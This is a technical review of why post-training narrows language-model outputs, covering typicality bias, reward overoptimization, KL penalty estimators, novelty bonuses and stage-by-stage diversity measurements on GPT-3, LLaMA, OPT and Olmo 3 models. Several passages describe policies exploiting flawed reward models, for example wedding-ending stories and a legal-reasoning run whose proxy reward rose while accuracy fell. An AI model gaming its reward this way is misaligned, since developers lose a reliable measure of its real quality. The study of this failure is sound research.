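The more probable answer tended to win. The fitted weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with Llama's probabilities and 0.65 with GLM's. An answer's chance of winning was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in probability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. In four other preference datasets, the more probable answer was preferred 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the preferences in one of these datasets.

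Of two equally correct answers, the more typical one may also be clearer or better organised, so part of α could reflect a reasonable preference for good writing.

To show how the bias affects training, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as true quality plus α log ref, where ref is the reference model's probability of the answer. Putting this into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

target ∝ ref^γ · exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

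Equally good answers therefore no longer keep the proportions they had in the reference model, because the bias raises those proportions to the power γ. If four equally good answers have reference probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and α is 0.57, their target probabilities at β = 1 are 48%, 31%, 16% and 5%. At β = 0.1, where γ is 6.7, the first answer gets 87%, the second 13% and the other two less than 1% between them.

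This derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token. For an answer of T tokens, the measured bias therefore corresponds to γ = 1 + α/(βT). With β = 0.1, γ is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.06 for a hundred-token one. The bias still matters for long answers. If one style is more probable than another by 0.2 nats per token, the bias alone roughly triples its odds relative to the other at this β. This effect is much smaller than the total collapse that γ = 6.7 would produce in long texts.

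More comparisons would not remove the bias toward typical text, since a reward model that fits the annotators better also fits their taste better. Using a language model as the judge instead of people may not help either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges favor text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it. It also reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly changes which text it favors as a judge. This is some evidence against a feedback loop in which narrower models become ever narrower judges.

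### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, a user asks for, say, five, with a probability for each. In their explanation, a collapsed model still has one most likely response to this prompt, but that response is now a varied list. The model also has its earlier answers in its context as it writes the next one.

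On poems, stories and jokes, the method raised an embedding-based diversity score to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with ordinary prompts. People also judged pairs of outputs, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

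For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. A later paper, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), casts more doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. It counted how many correct answers each prompt elicited to simple questions that have many. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when asked to list all the answers and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

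The models could still produce much of the variety missing from their single answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while with verbalized sampling it was about 30% after both stages. More than two-thirds of the fall under ordinary prompts happened during SFT, before any preference training, so typicality bias cannot directly explain that part. The bias may still have entered through the stronger models that wrote much of the SFT data.

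The extra variety was useful for distillation. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics problems with each type of prompt, then fine-tuned three small models on the problems, with solutions written by another model. The small models averaged 32.8% on three benchmarks before training. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems requested in lists raised it to 34.3%, and training on problems from the basic form of verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%. The method uses more tokens per request, and weaker models sometimes write worse when they have to produce a list with probabilities.

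### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized strongly enough against it learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Beyond some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization.

Researchers at OpenAI accidentally overoptimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever prompt they gave it, the text ended up describing a wedding party. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the model ended its story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The sentiment model was probably a weak one that rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. It also scored the text regardless of whether it suited the prompt, so the same ending scored best for every prompt, and the policy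 lost variety across prompts as well as within each one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization systematically. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

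They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Let d be the square root of KL(policy || initial policy), and set the initial gold score to zero. The gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d (u − v·d)

PPO: gold score = d (u − v·log d)

The constants u and v differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(u/v − 1). If u = 1 and v = 0.5, it peaks at a KL of 7.4 nats, and by 55 nats all the improvement is gone. Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not overoptimise more. PPO also needed a far larger KL than best-of-n for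 a similar gain, so one can't use KL to compare the amount of optimisation between different methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 300,000 comparisons. They asked how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

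σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves only slowly as their number grows. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the limit on useful KL by only about 2.3 nats. KL beyond that limit cannot raise the bound, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's mistakes. A curve of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in the measured gains. However, the experiments used best-of-n and a related reweighting of the policy, so they don't establish that PPO follows the same curve.

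Overoptimization can also occur without a learned model of human preferences. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal reasoning with a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of the run, 141 answers on a larger set of 320 questions had changed from right to wrong, and four from wrong to right. The answers had also become 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar degradation at high KL in DPO, which has no separate reward model, and in related methods.

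### Recognising and controlling a failing run

In an overoptimised run, as Lambert describes it, the training reward keeps climbing while separate evaluations peak and then decline. The answers become verbose and confident, or repeat rare tokens that happen to score well. Engineers therefore watch several other measurements, none of which is conclusive alone:

| Measurement | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
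|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference model | Rapid growth that doesn't level off | The task needs a large change |
| Entropy | A fall towards zero | Most prompts have one right answer |
| Answer length | Steady growth along with reward | Better answers need more detail |
| Repetition | A falling share of distinct n-grams | The task has a fixed format |
| Value loss, the critic's error in predicting reward | A jump that persists | The scale of the rewards has changed |

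*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking entropy, distinct n-grams and the spread of rewards, and treats a fall in all three at once as collapse. A high value loss is more a sign of an unreliable run than of lost variety, because the critic's bad predictions make PPO's updates noisy.

No single level of KL is safe for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a reward for entropy in Pythia models. KL grew roughly linearly in the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, which did not collapse immediately. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar levels of KL. In well-tuned runs with an ordinary KL penalty, KL rose at first and then increased only slowly.

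The KL penalty is the most common control, but it penalizes useful and harmful changes alike. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the run level off earlier on the same curve, much like stopping it early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Early stopping needs a measure of quality that the policy isn't optimising, such as new human comparisons. A second reward model can also work, but if it was trained on the same comparisons as the first, it may make the same mistakes.

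Developers can also mix pretraining text into the updates, as OpenAI did for some versions of InstructGPT. This adds a term proportional to the average log π(text) on ordinary documents, which is the same imitation objective as in SFT. The term mainly helps the model keep its general knowledge. A web page about gardening, for example, doesn't show how varied the answers to a request for a poem should be.

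### How software estimates the KL penalty

Nobody can calculate the exact KL between two language models over whole answers, because there are too many possible answers. Training software estimates it from the tokens that the policy has sampled. Let r be the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. The two common estimators are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 and K3 both average to the true KL divergence. If the policy gives two tokens 50% each and the reference gives them 90% and 10%, K1 is −0.59 for the first token and 1.61 for the second, while K3 is 0.21 and 0.81. Both pairs average 0.51. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, so many developers prefer it.

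Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that a correct estimate of the KL does not guarantee a correct gradient. Software can subtract the estimate from the reward, as RLHF with PPO traditionally does, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly, as GRPO does. Suppose the policy says "cat" 1% of the time and "dog" 99%, while the reference says each half the time. A penalty should bring "cat" back. The table gives the average change in the logit of "cat" from the penalty alone, with a learning rate and β of 1, next to what Shah and colleagues observed in training:

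| Estimator and position | Change in logit of "cat" | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | +0.05 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.44 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | +0.49 | Stable |

Only K1 in the reward gives the true reverse-KL gradient. The gradient of K1 in the loss averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. K3 in the reward pushes in the wrong direction here. For "cat", r is 50 and K3 is about 45, so the reward heavily penalizes the policy on the rare occasions when it produces the token it should recover.

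Using K3 in the loss gives the forward-KL gradient for each token, which is why it pulls so much harder on "cat". Common GRPO software uses K3 this way, so many runs that nominally use a reverse-KL penalty follow a different gradient. This makes it even harder to attribute their loss of variety to the direction of KL.

The training runs used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. K1 in the reward gave better final models than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training task. For Llama, it was 16% and 4%. To save time, policies are often trained on answers they generated several updates earlier, but such runs could become unstable without a penalty. Both stable versions helped in this setting too. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy,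 not variety, and because the automatic check was correct, there was no flawed reward model to exploit.

### Adding a reward for novelty

A developer can reward the policy for exploring instead of restraining it. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for tokens that lead to unfamiliar text. A small network uses the next token and an internal representation of the text so far to predict the representation that will follow. The bonus is the network's prediction error, and the policy receives it only when it picks a token other than its most probable one. The network trains alongside the policy, so its error shrinks for text that the policy produces often. The bonus therefore depends on the policy's past outputs, unlike the score from an ordinary reward model.

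Sun and colleagues trained four small models to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled ten summaries per post:

| Model | N-gram diversity: SFT | RLHF | With curiosity | Reward: RLHF | With curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.404 | 0.213 | 0.284 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.358 | 0.118 | 0.136 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.367 | 0.172 | 0.242 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.354 | 0.228 | 0.292 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

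The bonus recovered between 8% and 51% of the variety in wording that PPO had removed, without lowering the reward. It recovered less of the lost variety in meaning, only 6–18% as measured by average embedding similarity. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 also increased variety in Gemma-2B, but lowered the reward somewhat.

The reward scores come from the same reward model that the policies were trained against, so the scores alone are weak evidence of quality. MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, is a better check. Models trained with the bonus on general instructions scored 0.1 to 0.5 points higher on it than ordinary RLHF models. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their models generally remain less varied than the SFT models they started from. Other methods reward originality more directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one,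 CRPO, that scores novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

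## GPT-3 and the first controlled comparisons of RLHF with SFT

The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse spread partly because of text-davinci-002, an instruction-following descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI released to the public in 2022. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared it with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and found text-davinci-002 far more repetitive.

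### The number 97

When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. Small changes to the prompt usually left 97 as the most likely answer, while an entirely different prompt often produced another, such as 33. The most likely answer typically had a probability between 10% and 70%. If it had a probability of 70%, two independent answers would match about half the time, compared with about 1% if all 101 numbers were equally likely.

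The model could still vary its numbers under some prompts. When janus had it imitate a Python interpreter running a random-number function, its distribution was flatter than davinci's.

Text answers were similarly narrow. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer to this question, often giving each token a probability above 99%. When janus edited the reply partway through and let the model continue, it usually accommodated the edit and then returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word. janus called such endings attractors and found none in davinci, even at low temperatures.

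Raising the sampling temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4, little changed, and at 1.9, the text soon turned into nonsense. To see why, suppose one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives have 0.1% each, and 50,000 nonsense tokens share 0.01%. At a temperature of 1.9, the probability of the first token falls to 39%, but the sensible alternatives together rise to only 10%, while the nonsense tokens rise to 51%.

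### What OpenAI had actually done

janus attributed all this to RLHF, and the post's original title ended with "due to RLHF". The reasoning was much like the common view described earlier. Supervised training rewards a model for being no more confident than its data justify, so groundless confidence looked like the work of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own description also encouraged the mistake. OpenAI called RLHF the "core technique" behind its InstructGPT models, and a side note added that the versions available to customers used a "similar but slightly different" method.

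janus later learned from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not been through RLHF, and put a correction at the top of the post. OpenAI's index of its models named the method as FeedME, which is SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account. The best-known example of collapse under RLHF was therefore an example of collapse after SFT.

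This does not entirely rule out RLHF as a cause. According to Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, the rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, with few if any from base models. OpenAI did not say how it had trained those earlier models. If some had been trained with RLHF, the SFT model may have learned their narrowness from their outputs.

janus also had examples from models that really had been through reinforcement learning. One was the model that ended every story at a wedding party. Another was an OpenAI summariser, heavily overoptimised against its reward model, which fitted Reddit posts into a single template and repeated misspellings such as "postponees".

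### The comparison with text-davinci-003

OpenAI's next model, text-davinci-003, did go through RLHF, with PPO and a learned reward model. In a 2023 post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, other researchers at Conjecture gave it janus's prompts. When asked for a random number, it did not settle on 97. Across two of janus's prompts and two new ones, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than text-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003.

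They also tested one of janus's stranger examples, in which text-davinci-002 kept ending a story about an AI system's lawyer with the narrator walking out. Six of davinci's ten continuations also ended with somebody leaving, and three fell into endless repetition. However, they sampled at temperature 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

Commenters pointed out that the base model for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 was code-davinci-002, not davinci. This affects both posts, and some of the difference that janus saw may therefore have come from pre-training. The Conjecture researchers added code-davinci-002 to their comparison, which removed the one striking case where the base model had the lowest entropy.

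They suggested that RLHF might even protect variety because, unlike ordinary SFT, it has a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model. A small KL divergence limits how much entropy can change, but they acknowledged that their bound may be too loose to matter in practice. They also argued that if text-davinci-003 does not collapse, outputs from RLHF models probably did not cause the collapse in text-davinci-002. That inference is weak because text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002, so its outputs cannot have been in the earlier model's training data.

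### What token entropy misses

Gwern, a writer who had generated a lot of poetry with these models, replied that the measurements did not capture what users noticed. In Gwern's experience, davinci was the most varied of the three and text-davinci-003 the least. text-davinci-003 wrote greeting-card verse whatever the request and kept rhyming when told not to, while text-davinci-002 changed subject and form easily. Gwern argued that a model can have many choices for the next word and still reach the same outcome, as in a chess game between a grandmaster and a mediocre player, where many equally good moves can lead to the same victory.

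A calculation supports the objection. Suppose one model always writes the same story, ending at a wedding, but picks evenly between two synonyms in twenty places. It can produce about a million different texts, and its entropy is 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats. A second model picks evenly among eight plots and always words each plot the same way. Its entropy is log 8, or 2.1 nats, although a reader would find its stories much more varied.

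Next-token entropy is a good measure for the random-number prompt, though, because the number is the whole answer. So the Conjecture researchers' claim that text-davinci-003 is not stuck on 97 is compatible with Gwern's claim about its poems. Gwern's evidence is one experienced user's impression, with no samples scored blind.

Gwern suggested measuring distances between embeddings of whole outputs. The Conjecture researchers had already tried this with OpenAI's embedding model and given up, because the model placed similar completions far apart. Embeddings have improved since then, but *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* still counts embedding-based scores among the surface measures that miss repeated story patterns.

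### Calibration in GPT-4

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 provided firmer evidence of lower entropy after RLHF. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer 80% probability. The report shows that GPT-4 lost calibration after RLHF and that its answer probabilities became more concentrated, as *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* acknowledges in a later addition.

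The RLHF target distribution may explain this. Suppose that on a certain type of question, the reference model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and is perfectly calibrated. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the model can't tell which of these questions have answer A, then A gets an average reward of 0.6 and B gets 0.4. At β = 0.1, the target distribution gives A a probability of 92%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Always choosing A maximizes the average reward, so the reward does nothing to preserve the information in the original 60%.

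This is overconfidence more than mode collapse in the strict sense, because an exam question has only one correct answer and the model loses no equally good alternatives. RLHF does not always cause overconfidence. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, using models with 7 billion parameters. PPO reduced the calibration error of the base model LLaMA from 0.0212 to 0.0162, but increased that of an instruction-tuned LLaMA from 0.0081 to 0.0102.

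### Why SFT on selected samples narrows a model

text-davinci-002 shows that a model can become narrow without reinforcement learning, and the way its developer chose the training data may be enough to explain this. Suppose a model called ref writes the samples, and labellers accept answer y with probability a(y). Among the accepted samples, the answers have the distribution

selected(y) = ref(y) · a(y) / Z

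where Z makes the shares sum to one. SFT on these samples does what it normally does and copies the distribution of its data, but selection has already narrowed that distribution.

The formula has the same form as the RLHF target, ref · exp(r/β) / Z, with log a(y) as the reward and β = 1. If the developer samples from the new model, applies the same filter and trains again, a(y) becomes a(y)², which corresponds to β = 1/2. After k rounds, β is 1/k. Repeated rounds of SFT on filtered samples therefore have the same target distributions as RLHF with a progressively weaker KL penalty.

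How much one round narrows the model depends on the filter. A 7-out-of-7 rule preserves the proportions of any answers that labellers give top marks equally often. Best-of-n sampling narrows the model more because it uses only the ranking of the answers and ignores how far apart their scores are. The reference model in the earlier example gives four good answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If a reward model scores B, the second answer, slightly above the rest, the best of 16 samples is B whenever B appears at all, so B makes up 1 − 0.7^16, or 99.7%, of the selected data. This share is the same whether B's lead is 0.1 or 0.001. With a lead of 0.1, the RLHF target at β = 0.1 gives B only 54%.

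Longer answers hardly ever repeat, so one round of selection usually narrows their style or content without reducing them to a single text. Selecting the best of n also limits the KL divergence from the original distribution to at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16, so much larger changes require further rounds. The human-written demonstrations in text-davinci-002's training data may have offset some of the narrowing.

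### SuperHF: repeated selection, with and without a penalty

Mukobi and colleagues tested repeated selection directly. In their method, SuperHF, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, often 16, and a reward model picks the best one. The policy takes one SFT step on the chosen answers, then writes new ones. The loss is

KL(selected || policy) + β · KL(reference || policy)

Both terms are forward KL, so no part of the training uses a policy gradient. If the policy could fully minimise this loss in each round, it would become

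policy = (selected + β · reference) / (1 + β)

With β = 0.35, the mix is 74% selected answers and 26% reference model. In the four-answer example, repeated rounds would settle with B at 82% and the others at 10%, 5% and 3%. With β = 0, B would approach 100%. These numbers are a rough guide, because real training applies the loss token by token and takes only one step per round.

Mukobi and colleagues trained LLaMA with 7 billion parameters with and without the penalty. The run without it reached the highest reward but collapsed to very similar answers. In an otherwise identical run with β = 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and answers were about as similar to each other as the base model's. They measured similarity with METEOR, a score for comparing translations by their wording, on pairs of answers from the same set of test prompts, so it mainly measures variety across prompts.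 The collapsed models added apologies, irrelevant platitudes or claims to belong to a technology company's support team.

In a wider sweep, with β between 0 and 0.5 and five random seeds, more values of β gave both high reward and low similarity when training began from an instruction-tuned model. The similarity experiments show that SFT can collapse when a reward model repeatedly selects its training data, and that a penalty can largely prevent this. They do not establish that SuperHF preserves more variety than PPO, because they vary SuperHF's own settings.

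Mukobi and colleagues directly compared the reliability of SuperHF and PPO. While they searched for good training settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward, compared with 85% of the SuperHF runs. Once they had chosen the settings, both methods were about equally consistent across 20 seeds. Tuning PPO had taken months, though SuperHF's training runs took about six times as long as PPO's. The divergence rate depends on the settings they tried and on the PPO software of 2023, so it is weak evidence of how often a well-tuned run would diverge today.

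### SFT, best-of-n and PPO from the same base model

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made the comparison that was not possible with the OpenAI models. They held the base model, training prompts and reward model fixed so they could measure the effect of each stage. Their main model was LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, and they repeated the work with five sizes of OPT, an older family of open models.

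The task was to summarise Reddit posts. SFT used about 120,000 posts with summaries written by the posters, and the reward model learned from about 64,000 human comparisons. PPO started from the SFT model, with β = 0.05. A third method, best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, used the reward model without training the SFT model further, which helps separate the reward model's effect from PPO's.

To measure per-prompt variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. To measure variety across prompts, they took one summary of each post and scored the whole collection. They used three scores:

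- distinct n-grams, adjusted so that short texts have no advantage;
- embedding diversity, which is 1 minus the average similarity between outputs;
- logical diversity, which uses a model that detects whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another.

With LLaMA, PPO greatly reduced both n-gram and embedding diversity per prompt. Logical diversity hardly changed. The OPT experiments give exact embedding scores, averaged over three ways of dividing the Reddit data:

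| OPT parameters | Per prompt: SFT | Per prompt: PPO | Across prompts: SFT | Across prompts: best-of-n | Across prompts: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

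At 6.7 billion parameters, the PPO model wrote almost the same summary each time it was given the same post. Its 16 summaries of a post had an average similarity of 0.94. Their n-gram diversity score was 0.07, compared with 0.79 after SFT, and 16 identical texts would score about 0.06.

Some narrowing is reasonable here, because a short post may have only a few good summaries and some of the Reddit authors' own summaries are poor. None of the three scores accounts for quality, so the experiment cannot show how many of the lost summaries were as good as the remaining ones. But a good summary can be worded in many equally good ways, and the largest PPO model had lost nearly all of them.

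The evidence for collapse across prompts is much weaker. Kirk and colleagues describe their results as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes outputs more alike even when the prompts differ, but the difference between SFT and PPO was small with LLaMA. With OPT, the difference was clear at 125 million parameters, but at 6.7 billion all three scores were the same for SFT and PPO.

For LLaMA, best-of-16 had about as much n-gram and embedding diversity across prompts as SFT, or more. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain PPO's loss of diversity. That is fair, but the two methods also differ in how strongly they optimise the reward. Best-of-16 can move at most about 1.8 nats of KL divergence from the distribution it samples, and PPO usually moves much further.

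### A stronger penalty and less variety

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA with the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher values generally gave worse summaries, and they also gave less per-prompt variety. The loss of variety is surprising, because the penalty pulls the policy towards the more varied SFT model, so a larger β should lower reward somewhat but preserve variety.

This result contradicts the formula for the RLHF target, which approaches the SFT model as β grows. The policies with large β therefore probably ended up far from their targets. Possible causes include noise in the updates and a faulty implementation of the KL penalty, since Shah and colleagues showed that a KL estimate can be correct on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. Kirk and colleagues do not explain the result. It also conflicts with the SuperHF runs, where a penalty preserved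 variety, and with the curiosity experiments by Sun and colleagues, where a modest increase in β increased it. A developer would have to measure variety to know whether a larger β restores it.

### Instruction following and new kinds of input

For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used existing LLaMA models that the AlpacaFarm research project had trained with SFT and PPO. In initial tests, they found no meaningful difference in variety between the SFT and PPO models. They therefore showed a large loss of variety only for summarisation, although later papers often cite it as a result about RLHF in general.

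Kirk and colleagues suspect that the measures are at fault, because they suit short texts and PPO's answers to instructions were longer. Another possible explanation is the training data. AlpacaFarm's SFT examples came from text-davinci-003, which had already been trained with RLHF, so the SFT model may have learned a narrow range of answers from them, leaving less variety for PPO to remove.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how well each method works on inputs unlike its training data, using GPT-4 to compare each model's output with a reference answer. For summarisation, they trained the models on Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. Best-of-16 did better than PPO, and PPO better than SFT, on both kinds of text. All three did worse on news by about the same amount, so PPO's lead over SFT was about as large on news as on Reddit posts.

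Human judgements weaken the result for news further. Two people each rated a sample of 25 inputs per test set, and the table shows how often they and GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the reference:

| Model and text | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Reddit | 40% | 48% |
| SFT, Reddit | 40% | 40% |
| PPO, news | 24% | 30% |
| SFT, news | 8% | 30% |

The human evaluators saw no difference between PPO and SFT on news, while GPT-4's judgements strongly favoured PPO. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the evidence for PPO's advantage on news depends heavily on GPT-4's judgements.

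PPO had a clearer advantage in instruction following, where it did best on every test set. All three methods' performance dropped by about the same amount on AlpacaEval, a collection of varied instructions. On a harder set, in which each instruction had several connected steps, PPO's performance dropped much less than SFT's.

Kirk and colleagues describe their findings as a trade-off between generalisation and diversity, but the large loss of diversity appears mainly in summarisation, and the better generalisation to unfamiliar inputs mainly in instruction following. The experiments therefore don't show that a model must give up diversity to generalise. The summarisation results alone support a simpler trade-off, in which PPO writes summaries that are better on average but much less varied.

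### Which stage, and which kind of variety

These models are small and old, and their absolute scores are a poor guide to current assistants, whose developers use different data, different reward models and often several rounds of training. The matched comparison can still rule out universal claims. It shows that PPO can remove nearly all variety among responses to the same prompt while leaving variety across prompts almost intact, and that a KL penalty is not guaranteed to prevent this loss.

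O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, tracked how the variety of a model's output changed through each stage of a controlled training pipeline. They measured both how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token and how much its complete outputs differ. SFT and reward-based training affected the two measures differently, so which stage appears responsible for the collapse may depend on the measure used. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites them as attributing collapse in creative tasks to the reward stage.

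The two measures can disagree because small uncertainties add up over a text. An average entropy of 0.1 nats per token, which is close to certainty, adds up to 10 nats over 100 tokens, equivalent to about 22,000 equally likely texts. Next-token probabilities alone are not enough to tell whether those texts differ only in wording or tell different stories, which was Gwern's objection to the comparison of the GPT-3 models.

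Later work has repeated parts of the comparison on newer models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the effective number of plausible next steps as a model writes. Post-training a model as an assistant reduces that number, which often falls further as an answer continues. This token-level measure of variety complements Kirk and colleagues' scores for whole summaries.

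Other results attribute more of the collapse to SFT. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that SFT often narrows the range of meanings in a model's outputs, and that the problem gets worse as models grow. The OPT results show a slight hint of this trend, with embedding diversity per prompt after SFT falling from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.45 in the largest. Gwern's later page, *Generative AI mode collapse*, names both RLHF and instruction tuning as causes.

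*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that earlier studies attributed collapse to DPO in storytelling, the reward stage in creative tasks and SFT in reasoning. These studies used different models as well as different tasks, so their disagreement doesn't show that the stage responsible depends on the task. Separating the effects of task and model requires measuring several tasks after every stage of the same model's training, which the paper does with Olmo 3.

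## Olmo 3: variety measured after every training stage

The Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo 3's weights after every stage of post-training, so outsiders can measure how each stage changed the model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, including the base model.

### Three lineages from one base model

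The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million answers, with reasoning, from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so this stage is distillation in its simplest form. The next stages are DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.

The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and adds about 2.2 million examples without reasoning. These come from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO then uses about 260,000 pairs, some judged by a GPT model, and the reinforcement-learning stage is the same as Think's.

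The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Two were trained on mathematics, two on code, one on following instructions and one on general tasks.

None of these lineages includes classic RLHF, which uses PPO and a reward model trained on human preferences. Their reinforcement learning uses a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and most of the rewards are automatic checks of mathematics, code and instruction following. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, lists two verifiers of general quality among the rewards for the 7-billion-parameter Think model. The report shows that this model's KL divergence from its reference model grew gradually during training.

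Karouzos and colleagues tested all the models on 15 tasks covering summarisation, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested topics. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, with about 500 prompts for most tasks, and removed any reasoning from the answers before scoring them. Their main score is the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. They also calculated a Vendi score from the same embeddings, an n-gram score adjusted for length, and a score for how often answers contradict each other.

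### How much each stage removed

The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The average distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers in a set of 16, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

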